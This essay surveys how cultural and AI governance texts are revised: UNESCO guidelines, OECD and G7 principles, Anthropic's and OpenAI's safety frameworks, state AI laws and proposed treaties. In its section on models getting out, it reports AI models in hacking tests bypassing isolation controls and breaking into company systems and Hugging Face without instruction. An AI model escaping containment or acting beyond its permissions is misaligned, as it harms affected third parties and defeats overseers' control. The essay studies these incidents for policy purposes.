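Under clause 2.2.1, governments would support "the development of large language models in a plurality of languages", partly by creating good datasets in minority and Indigenous languages. IFCCD objects that the wording is not technologically neutral and would steer public money towards a few dominant companies. The federation proposes replacing "large language models" with "initiatives by the public and private sectors, as well as civil society", and requiring the free, prior and informed consent of the language communities. If the clause stays, it wants at least to remove "large" or refer to AI systems in general.

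The 2017 guidelines recommend that civil society groups use blogs and "electronic information bulletins", examples that quickly became dated. This does little harm, because a group that prefers podcasts can ignore the list. A dated term is a bigger problem when it sets the scope of a duty or a budget. If better systems replace large language models, a ministry following clause 2.2.1 closely would be funding outdated technology, so IFCCD is right about the term.

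Its replacement, "initiatives", is too broad. A government could satisfy the clause by holding a poetry festival, even if speakers of a small language still had no software that could process their language. "AI systems" would keep the purpose of the clause and take longer to become outdated. Supporting language models also doesn't have to mean supporting the largest companies, since a university or a public broadcaster can build one.

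The objection about consent is stronger. The joint statement argues that giving good data to lightly regulated companies does not fix bias. A community that helps assemble recordings of its language "in partnership" may have no say in who uses them later. IFCCD also read a clause encouraging the inclusion of works from developing countries in training data as implying an exception to copyright. The clause doesn't mention one, but the drafters could easily add a sentence ruling it out.

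Two ideas of neutrality underlie these disputes. Marie-Julie Desrochers, IFCCD's secretary general, told the committee that the principle means both that the convention applies whatever the technology and that its instruments should not promote any particular one. The convention's words clearly support the first idea. Support for the second is harder to find there, since Article 12 asks the parties to promote the use of new technologies and the 2017 guidelines encourage digital tools. Someone who accepts only the first can call the draft neutral, as the International Authors Forum did when it welcomed the "continued commitment to a technologically neutral approach". IFCCD applied both and found that several clauses were not neutral.

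A technology-neutral treaty can have guidelines that name technologies. The cybercrime committee's note on ransomware is useful to prosecutors because it is specific, and the treaty itself still covers later developments. But specific guidelines need frequent revision. The World Heritage Committee revises its text about every two years, whereas the 2017 digital guidelines will be at least ten years old when they are replaced. If the parties expect another decade to pass before the next revision, they should give IFCCD's advice on wording more weight than the argument for it alone would justify.

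### Whose comments reached UNESCO

The consultation was public, and IFCCD's documents are an example of useful comments on a draft. IFCCD printed its amendments next to the original clauses, gave reasons for each, and offered fallback wording in case the parties rejected a deletion, so a delegate could have proposed the amendments as written.

The response was less broad than a list of signatories suggests. The songwriters' confederation CISAC alone represents more than four million creators, but the submissions were not all independent. The authors' forum expressly endorsed those of CISAC and IFCCD and repeated some of their arguments almost word for word. The seven bodies behind the joint statement mostly speak for people who already earn money from their work or from rights in it. None specialises in minority languages or represents artists who work mainly with AI, though these are the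 people the disputed clauses were meant to help.

IFCCD also has close ties to some governments. Canada's and Quebec's culture ministers spoke at its side event during the February session, and CDCE praised Quebec's leadership on the protocol. Such ties are common and nobody hid them, but they make it hard to tell whether the committee allowed more time because of the campaign or because delegations had their own doubts. The next draft will be better evidence of the campaign's influence.

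### What changed in national law after 2017

No government is known to have changed its law because of the 2017 guidelines. Several laws do what the guidelines recommend, but the ideas often came from governments that had shaped the text.

Canada is the clearest example. Its delegation promoted "discoverability", meaning how easily people come across local works online, and the guidelines adopted the term. Canada's Online Streaming Act of 2023 allows the regulator to require large services to make Canadian programmes discoverable but forbids it to require a specific algorithm, so even in Canada the guidelines' provisions on recommendation algorithms had limited effect. In the EU, a 2018 directive requires on-demand services such as Netflix to fill at least 30% of their catalogues with European works and give them prominence. The European Commission had proposed it in May 2016, a year before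 the parties approved the guidelines.

The four-yearly reports are not enough to show whether the guidelines influenced national policies, because governments list their policies in them but seldom explain where the policies came from. Kulesz analysed an earlier set in 2014 and found that many parties had already adopted digital measures for culture, three years before the guidelines existed. Similar measures in later reports are therefore weak evidence of the guidelines' influence.

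UNESCO's follow-up concentrated on planning. Its *Roadmap for the implementation of the guidelines* (2019) offered governments an open template with examples of good practice, and a 2020 document reviewed the national roadmaps. A later programme to help policymakers in developing countries learn from one another depended on voluntary contributions, according to UNESCO. Plans and training may have helped ministries that were starting from nothing. IFCCD has called for stronger monitoring to assess whether governments carry out the guidelines.

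The guidelines may matter more as a defence of national cultural policy than as instructions to governments. Vlassis records that their sponsors wanted to keep room for cultural policy when states sign trade agreements, and the text encourages governments to put cultural clauses in those agreements. A minister who wants to regulate a streaming service can point to a text that every party's delegation had the chance to approve. This helps at home and in talks with other parties. It helps less against the United States, because the United States is not a party and Article 20 of the convention leaves obligations under other treaties unchanged. US trade officials have listed Canada's act as a barrier to trade. A protocol on AI would face the same obstacle, since it could not bind the United States, where most of the largest AI companies are based.

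## 2019 to 2026: International AI principles and company safety commitments

The United States never joined the cultural diversity convention, but its governments have endorsed several non-binding texts on AI, and American companies have signed others. Most of these texts are not attached to a treaty, so no COP revises them, and the organisations and companies that wrote them do so instead.

### Principles for governments

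The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, started work on AI in 2016 and adopted its AI principles in May 2019. Five concern AI systems, including their transparency and security, and the other five concern government policy. The G20 countries, which include China and Russia, adopted principles based on the OECD's a month later.

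The OECD has since revised the text in two steps. Its 2019 definition of an AI system covered machines that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, which fitted a credit-scoring program better than a chatbot. In November 2023 the members added "content" to the list of outputs and stopped requiring that people define the objectives. In May 2024 they revised the principles to say that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm, and to mention misinformation for the first time. The principles do not require any specific action, but the revision was fast for an international organisation, coming about a year and a half after ChatGPT brought generative AI to wide public attention.

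UNESCO's member states adopted a longer text, the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, in November 2021. It rules out social scoring and mass surveillance and asks governments to report on their progress every four years.

The G7 governments addressed companies directly in their Hiroshima code of October 2023, which lists eleven actions for developers of the most advanced systems, such as testing models before and after release and publishing their limitations. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework, under which companies answer a questionnaire and the OECD publishes the answers. In its entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI says that it worked with more than 100 outside testers, speaking 45 languages, before it launched its GPT-4o model. The entry describes this effort but not what the testers found, which readers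 have to look up in OpenAI's own documents. The closest parallel to the reporting framework is the annual forms of the Biological Weapons Convention.

### A convention and two UN bodies

The Council of Europe, which also hosts the cybercrime convention, opened a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in September 2024. The first signatories included the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, three of them from Council of Europe members, and was not yet in force at the end of 2025.

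Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe took part in the negotiations. Five were Latin American, and none were from Africa or from South, Southeast or continental East Asia, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). Cameroon and Ghana became observers on the Council's AI committee in 2025, after the text was final.

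The convention's obligations are loose. A government can apply the rules to private companies or choose "other appropriate measures", and it can exclude national security. Once the treaty is in force, a COP will supervise it and can recommend how to interpret and apply the text. Governments must report to the COP within two years of joining. An amendment needs acceptance by every party, a stricter requirement than the two-thirds threshold that has held up the marine geoengineering amendment since 2013. Almost all adaptation to new AI systems will therefore have to come from the COP's interpretations, just as the cybercrime treaty's committee interpreted how that treaty applies to ransomware.

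The UN General Assembly created two more bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty experts, whom the Assembly appointed in February 2026 over American objections. They summarise the evidence once a year and may not prescribe policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments and others together for discussion, with sessions planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both bodies cover only non-military AI. The ozone treaty's expert panels are similar in form, but they report to parties that can tighten binding limits at the same meeting, whereas the Dialogue cannot adopt rules.

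### What companies promised in Seoul

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In a safety framework, a company says which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risks below those thresholds, it promised, "in the extreme", not to develop or release the model.

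OpenAI published a progress report just before the deadline, the Paris summit (OpenAI, 2025). Williams and Freund, writing for the policy institute GovAI, counted twelve companies with frameworks in March 2026 (*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*), so at least eight of the twenty signatories had none a year after the deadline. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, lists what the published frameworks share, including conditions for halting development and plans for updating the policy.

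Later summits mostly moved on to other subjects. In Paris, around sixty countries signed a general statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom declined. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, companies made new promises to share data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages. Neither summit set up a body to judge whether a company's framework was good enough, or whether the company could weaken it after publication. Two companies' revisions to their frameworks show why the lack of such a body matters.

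### Anthropic's policy, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, before the Seoul summit. By July 2026 the policy had reached its ninth version.

The original policy matched safeguards to capabilities. Anthropic would test whether a model could, for example, help somebody make a biological weapon. Each level of danger required a set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level (ASL). If a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready, the company would stop developing and deploying the model until they were.

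Anthropic first loosened the policy after some small lapses. In a version history, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of tests in the policy's first year three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It considered the safety risk minimal. The October 2024 version extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, because the old schedule had led teams to put frequency ahead of quality. A regulator would not normally double a deadline because a company had missed it by three days, but outsiders could hardly have discovered these lapses if Anthropic had not reported them.

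A more important change was to an exception for what rivals might do, which Williams and Freund trace through the policy's versions. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, it could do so if another developer was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In version 3.0, of February 2026, the exception became the normal rule. Anthropic removed the language committing it to pause, and it moved its strongest security standard, meant to stop hostile states from stealing a model, to a list of "industry-wide recommendations". The commitments drifted through successive revisions, each of which had an argument behind it.

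Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) gives the main argument against unilateral commitments, which is that if one developer pauses and others don't, those with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer reported. Williams and Freund mention a second argument, that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one would have been so burdensome.

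The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the subject think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now consider all such commitments worthless. Anthropic can answer that the exception was always there, in a footnote. Williams and Freund accept this but say the company gave the impression of a binding promise and did not correct it. On balance, they still prefer the new policy, because they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused and think honesty about that is better than a promise it would not keep. They worry that other companies will copy the retreat without the new reporting that came with it.

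The argument about rivals is sound as far as it goes. Governments make the same calculation, which is why many treaties enter into force only after a minimum number of states have ratified. Anthropic's policy now has something similar in an appendix with three cases:

- If Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay development and release until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
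- If all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it does.
- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could afford, it will make "a significant effort" to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

A treaty's depositary counts the ratifications, whereas Anthropic itself decides whether its rivals' safety measures are strong enough to trigger its promise, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to judge this. Its position also conflicts with its Seoul commitment not to develop a model whose risks it could not contain, since it now says that it might go ahead if others do. No signatory or government has a procedure for deciding whether this is a breach.

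Anthropic has found it especially hard to write a threshold for when AI starts to speed up AI research dramatically. An earlier version of its Responsible Scaling Policy set a lower threshold, a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Crossing it would have required a written case that the risks were under control. On 10 February 2026 the company said that its latest model had not crossed this threshold, but that it was becoming hard to be sure. Version 3.0 removed the threshold two weeks later. Anthropic did publish a report on the model's capacity for sabotage, one of the risks the written case was meant to address.

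The remaining threshold is roughly a doubling of the speed of progress. If more computing power and better algorithms normally multiply a model's "effective scale" by 9 in a year, the threshold is met when it grows by a factor of about 81 in one year, which is two normal years' growth. In July 2026 the company added that if AI tools doubled the pace while other factors halved it, the threshold would not be met, since progress would not be accelerating. This makes sense for detecting an explosion in capabilities, but a company could come to depend on AI for much of its research without triggering the rule.

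### OpenAI's framework and its first Critical model

OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) distinguishes two levels of dangerous capability. A "High" model significantly increases an existing risk, and OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing it. A "Critical" model creates a new kind of threat, and OpenAI also needs safeguards during development. Until it has specified those safeguards, it must "halt further development".

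The rewrite dropped some risks from the framework. For example, OpenAI moved persuasion, such as the use of models for political manipulation, to its ordinary usage rules. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) presented the changes as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi objects that the framework applies only to dangers that somebody has already named and can measure. The chemical weapons schedules have the same limit, but the treaty also contains a general ban on chemical weapons.

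OpenAI also added a clause about rivals. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce it publicly. Its safeguards must also stay stronger than the rival's, though this requires little if the rival's are weak. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing even a model with critical risk if a competitor had already done so, whereas it had previously ruled out anything above "medium". The clause about rivals was the bigger change, and the contrast between the old and new limits is a little too strong, because the old limit applied to the risk left after safeguards and the new one also requires safeguards.

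Sixteen months later, on 7 August 2026, the company decided that Astra, a model in development, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in one type of training for models the company planned to release. The company had also put its largest planned training run on hold and stopped many Astra workloads until they met stricter security rules. Automated monitors now had to cover all training and testing in which its more capable models used tools, and they used computing power equal to about 20% of the amount being monitored. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating and set out plans for a release with stronger safeguards.

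The threshold therefore had real and expensive effects. But OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model came near the Critical level, and it was still promising that update in August 2026. It was therefore writing the standard in the same weeks that it had to meet it. Who was left to do the testing is also disputed. The first framework gave that job to a dedicated Preparedness team. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team in July, which OpenAI denies.

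Revisions at the two companies have gone in every direction.

| Company and date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Full evaluations every six months instead of three | Looser |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Persuasion leaves the framework | Looser |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safeguards may fall if a rival lacks them | Conditional on rivals |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | The current security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Looser |
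| Anthropic, February 2026 | Pausing and the strongest security depend on competitors | Conditional on rivals |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Regular reports on overall risk, including some unreleased models | Tighter |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | A trust that oversees the company can order outside reviews of those reports and must approve the reviewers | Tighter |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Unredacted reports go to at least 200 employees, no longer to all with regular clearance | Looser |
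| OpenAI, August 2026 | Monitoring covers all training and testing with tools for its more capable models | Tighter |

Anthropic tightened mainly the rules on reporting and monitoring, and loosened mainly those on when it has to stop. Williams and Freund point out that the new reports still rely on self-reporting, with Anthropic setting its own goals and judging its own progress.

### When a promise becomes law

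The company frameworks became the model for binding rules within about two years. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it, and can be fined up to $1 million for each violation. They may still weaken the framework, which companies could once do quietly, but must now publish the new text and their reasons within 30 days.

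Companies have responded by writing a second document. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework for laws such as SB 53. OpenAI published its own, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026, and says that its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices beyond what the law requires (OpenAI, 2026). Those additional practices may therefore be the ones no regulator can enforce. But the new framework also includes a risk tier for "harmful manipulation", which is close to the persuasion risk that OpenAI had dropped a year earlier. The EU's code of practice requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation.

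New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027. It requires serious safety incidents to be reported within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. In July 2026, Illinois passed a law requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to do so. The audits would address the complaint that companies assess their own work, provided the auditors do not depend financially on any one developer.

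The EU went further with its AI Act, which has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Providers can sign a voluntary code of practice that describes one way to meet these duties, as Anthropic and OpenAI have, or they must show compliance by other means. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By comparison, California's maximum fine for one violation is 0.2% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue.

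Few other governments have gone this far. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions that host no leading AI developer, counting the EU as one, and found that 22% of the jurisdictions' provisions on general-purpose AI were in binding law. Only the EU required developers to evaluate their models.

| Subject | First concern | First guidance | Binding rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 2016 | 2019, OECD principles | 2024, EU AI Act, with duties phased in |
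| Severe risks from the most capable models | 2023 | 2023, Hiroshima code | 2025 in the EU, 2026 in California |
| Independent audits of developers' safety | 2023 | 2024, Seoul commitments, in general terms | 2028 in Illinois |

### What happened when models got out

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills inside its own research systems, with some safeguards turned down to measure their full ability. The models bypassed the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Schwab and colleagues record that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, counted nineteen unsanctioned actions against real systems or people in ten test runs. Anthropic disclosed four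 break-ins by Claude models that had been told they were in a simulation, although a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed similar cases.

The public learned of all this mainly because the developers and the British institute published accounts. It is doubtful that SB 53 required a report. Three of its four kinds of "critical safety incident" involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and nobody was hurt. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but excludes behaviour in tests designed to provoke it. A hacking test is not quite a test designed to provoke deception, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the exclusion applies. Reports to the state are also confidential, so outsiders cannot see whether a company filed one. There is a wider gap, according to research cited by Schwab and colleagues, because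 neither SB 53 nor the EU rules require companies to report near misses.

Signatories of the EU code promise to manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, including development, and to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. The AI Act, however, excludes research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, and some lawyers think this puts the incidents beyond the Commission's reach. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly within weeks.

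The companies acted sooner. OpenAI restricted its research systems immediately after the Hugging Face incident and later paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again, from 20 September to 1 October, because a research model had gained limited internet access. It described that pause in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. In between, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any large run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The company has also asked governments for binding security requirements. Although tobacco regulators would be suspicious of an industry offering to help write its own rules, OpenAI is at least asking for enforceable law.

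So far, the only known consequences for the companies are those they imposed on themselves. New York's reporting deadline and Illinois's audits were not yet in force when the models escaped. If the Commission opens its investigations, it will judge Anthropic and OpenAI partly against a code that both signed voluntarily.

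## 2023 to 2026: Proposals for AI agreements that can be revised quickly

Since 2023, researchers have tried to design AI agreements that would bind governments but be quick to update. Governments have often needed a decade to change a treaty, while Anthropic and OpenAI can rewrite their safety frameworks in a day.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the early proposals. Most would regulate a model according to its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Training compute is a rough guide to how capable a model will be, and inspectors can count the chips that supply it. But the proposed thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given ability. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who proposed the lowest threshold,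 would require the parties to meet at least once a year to review it. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest revising such thresholds as often as every couple of months.

### The draft agreement on superintelligence

The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group. They want to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans until researchers know how to do it safely, which might take decades. They argue that the agreement's limits have to be cautious because nobody can predict at what scale a model becomes dangerous. They also argue that a country that stopped alone would achieve little, and estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause.

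The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. Owners of more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. The draft also restricts research into better training methods, because they would make the limits less effective every year.

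| Change | Who decides | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds, technical definitions and inspection methods | A technical body, but the United States or China can veto | Not specified |
| Urgent changes to thresholds, chip-cluster sizes and the scope of banned research | The technical body's director alone, if waiting would be a security risk | At once, for 30 days; then both governments must approve |
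| The main text, including purposes and governance | An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, by consensus | When they agree |
| Assessment of the whole agreement | A conference of all parties every three years | The draft gives the conference no power to amend |

This is faster than any convention now in force because it leaves most governments out of the decision. They can recommend amendments, but two states can bind all the others without ratification. A government that objects can leave with a year's notice, but must first give up or disable its large chip clusters. Scher and colleagues argue that an agreement is most flexible when few parties have to approve changes, and that those two governments would dominate anyway. Other powerful states could join the Council, but each would add another veto.

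The draft works badly when the United States and China disagree. An emergency limit lapses after 30 days unless both governments approve it, so either could end a restriction that mainly affected its own laboratories. The draft is also unclear about ordinary changes, because one article has the technical body propose them and another lets it make them. A reader cannot tell whether a change takes effect if both governments stay silent, a detail on which tacit acceptance in shipping depends.

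Other critics reject the premise. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) objects that the case for a treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book that the draft starts from, overlooks catastrophes involving weaker systems, such as those caused by human malice, and assumes that governments must decide now. Scher and colleagues answer that waiting makes a halt harder to enforce, because chips spread and because an already dangerous model needs controls on its use as well as on training. They accept that the political will does not exist yet, and suggest starting with hotlines, declarations and voluntary disclosure.

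### An agreement with an end date

A government may hesitate to sign a halt without knowing how it ends. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, found that none of eight earlier arms control and environmental agreements specified conditions under which the whole treaty would end. Most dealt only with a state that wanted to leave early.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement that sets limits at the start. During those five years, a new organisation would write the conditions for relaxing the limits, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could withdraw at four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, because four months is the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. The ozone negotiators agreed in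 1985 to do research and left the limits for later, but Finke thinks AI moves too fast for that.

One of Finke's examples shows why the conditions are hard to write in advance. Testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that relied on the first test would have relaxed its limits for a system that failed the second.

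The plan's weakness is its end date. A government that wants the limits gone only has to withhold its agreement to renew them, which is how the biodiversity convention lost its horizon scanning after a single term. Finke also notes that companies expecting a fixed limit to expire could spend the time preparing to race. Still, some governments would probably sign a five-year agreement but not one lasting decades.

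### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025), in *Treaty-Following AI*, propose designing AI agents to comply with treaties. Governments are likely to use these agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, for more of their military, intelligence and economic work. Under the proposal, a state's agents would follow its orders unless an order would breach a designated treaty. If the treaty protected power grids from cyberattack, an agent told to shut down a rival's grid would interpret the treaty, conclude that the order was illegal and refuse.

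They give three reasons. Checking how a state uses its agents could expose its secrets, countries ahead in AI may later break promises to share its benefits, and agents without legal limits might exploit loopholes. The design might also make revision faster, because agents could apply a new text as soon as the parties agreed on it. But an agent would have to know how much legal weight each text carries, and for four years this was unclear for the Glasgow decision on 1.5°C. Maas and Olasunkanmi therefore consider writing special rules of interpretation into such treaties, or creating a body to settle disputes.

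*Mind The Gap* (2026) identifies a technical gap in the proposal, which assumes that an agent can reflect on a legal question and decide to refuse. An agent can also be misinformed, as the Claude models were in the 2026 break-ins, and a clear treaty would not correct that. Governments would have to check that their rivals were running the obedient version, which would bring back some of the monitoring the design was meant to avoid.

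### Framework conventions and standards bodies

José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas prefer a framework convention, a broad treaty that leaves the details to later protocols. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Villalobos and Maas fear that separate treaties on each AI problem would fragment the law. They also like that a framework can set firm duties where governments agree and loose ones where they do not. To help ensure that the details are filled in, they would list the planned protocols at the start, with deadlines.

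*Governance by Design* (2026) criticises the existing example, the Council of Europe's AI convention, for binding states but not AI agents or platforms, and for lacking institutions that could keep up with autonomous systems. Another objection, based on the treaty record, is that negotiators easily miss deadlines, as those working on the biological weapons convention did in 2025.

Robert Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organisation that would avoid much of the treaty-making by writing standards and certifying countries that enforce them. Certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones, much as the ozone treaty bans trade in controlled chemicals with non-members. Standards are easier to rewrite than treaties. But trade pressure works only if the largest markets apply it. If the United States or China stayed outside, its trading partners would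 have to choose between certification and access to its models. Some of the researchers in Scholefield and colleagues' review conclude that neither new treaties nor new institutions are feasible soon, and would strengthen the existing ones.

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being* (2025), largely written by Chinese institutions, proposes a system centred on the UN, with periodic reviews of safety standards. A UN treaty would include more countries, but the important ones might not join. In *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us about global AI*, Javadi thinks a strong UN treaty could end up like the nuclear weapons ban, which no nuclear power has joined.

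### How long the older treaties took

All these designs try to shorten the delay between a new technology and a rule for it. In the table, "binding rule" gives the year a rule took effect, and the brackets show the number of years since the first concern.

| Treaty or body | Technology | First concern | First guidance | Binding rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone treaties | CFCs | 1974 | 1977 (3) | 1989 (15) |
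| IMO | Ships' greenhouse gases | 1997 | 2009 (12) | 2013 (16) |
| IMO | Autonomous ships | 2017 | 2019 (2) | 2032, planned (15) |
| World Heritage | Wind and solar projects | By 2022 | 2025 (at least 3) | None |
| Biological weapons | Genetic engineering | Mid-1970s | 1980 (about 5) | Covered from the start |
| Chemical weapons | Novichok agents | 2018 | None | 2020 (2) |
| Chemical weapons | Aerosolised drugs | 2002 | 2021 (19) | Covered from the start, in the majority's view |
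| Biodiversity | Modified organisms | 1992 | 2010 (18) | 2003 (11) |
| Biodiversity | Gene drives | 2016 | 2024 (8) | None of their own |
| Tobacco | E-cigarettes | 2010 | 2014 (4) | None of their own |
| Tobacco | Heated tobacco | 2016 | 2018 (2) | Covered from the start |
| London treaties | Ocean fertilization | 2007 | 2008 (1) | Adopted 2013, not in force |
| Cybercrime | Ransomware | 2017 | 2022 (5) | Covered from the start |
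| Rights of the child | Digital media | 2014 | 2021 (7) | Covered in general terms |
| Conventional weapons | Blinding lasers | 1986 | None | 1998 (12) |
| Conventional weapons | Autonomous weapons | 2013 | 2019 (6) | None |
| Cultural diversity | AI in creative work | 2018 | 2027 at the earliest (9) | None |

Where guidance now exists, the median wait for it was five years. Five new binding rules are in force, and four of them took more than a decade. The fifth, on Novichok agents, updated a list that every party had already accepted. The entries marked "covered from the start" had no gap in the law, because the original treaty defined its subject broadly. The median is only a rough guide, because the start dates are partly a matter of judgement and these technologies are not a random sample.

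### Three months against five years

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models choose experiments, one of the skills that drives AI progress. Each model directed a fixed coding agent through eight AI research problems, and the study compared how much computing the model and the best human expert on each problem needed to reach the same score. A model that needs 10 hours on a chip where the expert needs 20 is twice as efficient. The best model was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts. Among leading models, this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results doubled only every 14.6 months.

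| Time between meetings | Growth in efficiency | Growth in final results |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 4-fold | 1.3-fold |
| Two years (biodiversity conferences) | 256-fold | 3-fold |
| Three years (reviews in the superintelligence draft) | 4,096-fold | 5.5-fold |
| Five years (weapons treaty reviews) | About a million-fold | 17-fold |

The efficiency column is an illustration, not a forecast. It extrapolates from less than a year of data, and the uncertainty in the doubling time (1.7 to 5 months) puts the two-year figure anywhere between 28-fold and about 18,000-fold. A million-fold gain would mean matching an expert's 40 hours of computing in a seventh of a second, which is too short to train anything useful. Jaffe and Sherburn call their extrapolations naive. Their problems were small and easy to score, and when they hid the scoring method from two models, the models' efficiency fell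 by roughly half. The test also does not measure danger. But even the slower column implies large changes between reviews held every five years.

### Changing one number by each route

If a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and somebody then finds a method that needs a tenth of the computing, the parties must lower the limit to 10²³ to keep the ban as strict. Other improvements would continue while they waited for the new limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability has fallen about threefold a year. The last column shows how much further it would fall during the wait.

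| Route | Precedent | Time to take effect | Further fall in computing needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal amendment | Kyoto Protocol targets | 8 years | 7,000-fold |
| Protocol | Tobacco smuggling | Nearly 6 years | 600-fold |
| Tacit acceptance | Ships' digital radio | 27 months | 12-fold |
| Annex change | Chemical weapons lists, if nobody objects | 12 months | 3-fold |
| Annex change with no opt-out | Ozone adjustment of 1990 | 8 months after the vote | 2-fold |
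| COP decision | Heated tobacco | At once, when the COP next meets | Up to 9-fold in a two-year wait |
| Expert interpretation | Comment on the right to water | About a year | 3-fold |
| Emergency change | Superintelligence draft; no treaty precedent | At once, for 30 days | Negligible |

Under either of the two slowest routes, the new limit would be far out of date by the time it took effect. Even tacit acceptance would be too slow, since the limit would fall tenfold while the computing needed fell another twelvefold. Expert interpretation would not work, because experts cannot interpret 10²⁴ to mean 10²³. A COP could announce the lower number in an afternoon, but only as advice unless the treaty made such decisions binding. The ozone procedure works best of the routes governments have used. The EU's AI Act avoids the problem by letting an agency change the number, as did President Biden's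 2023 order on AI.

The threefold rate is a past average, and the draft's ban on research is meant to lower it. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, saved about two years' worth of computing.

### Four design choices and the record

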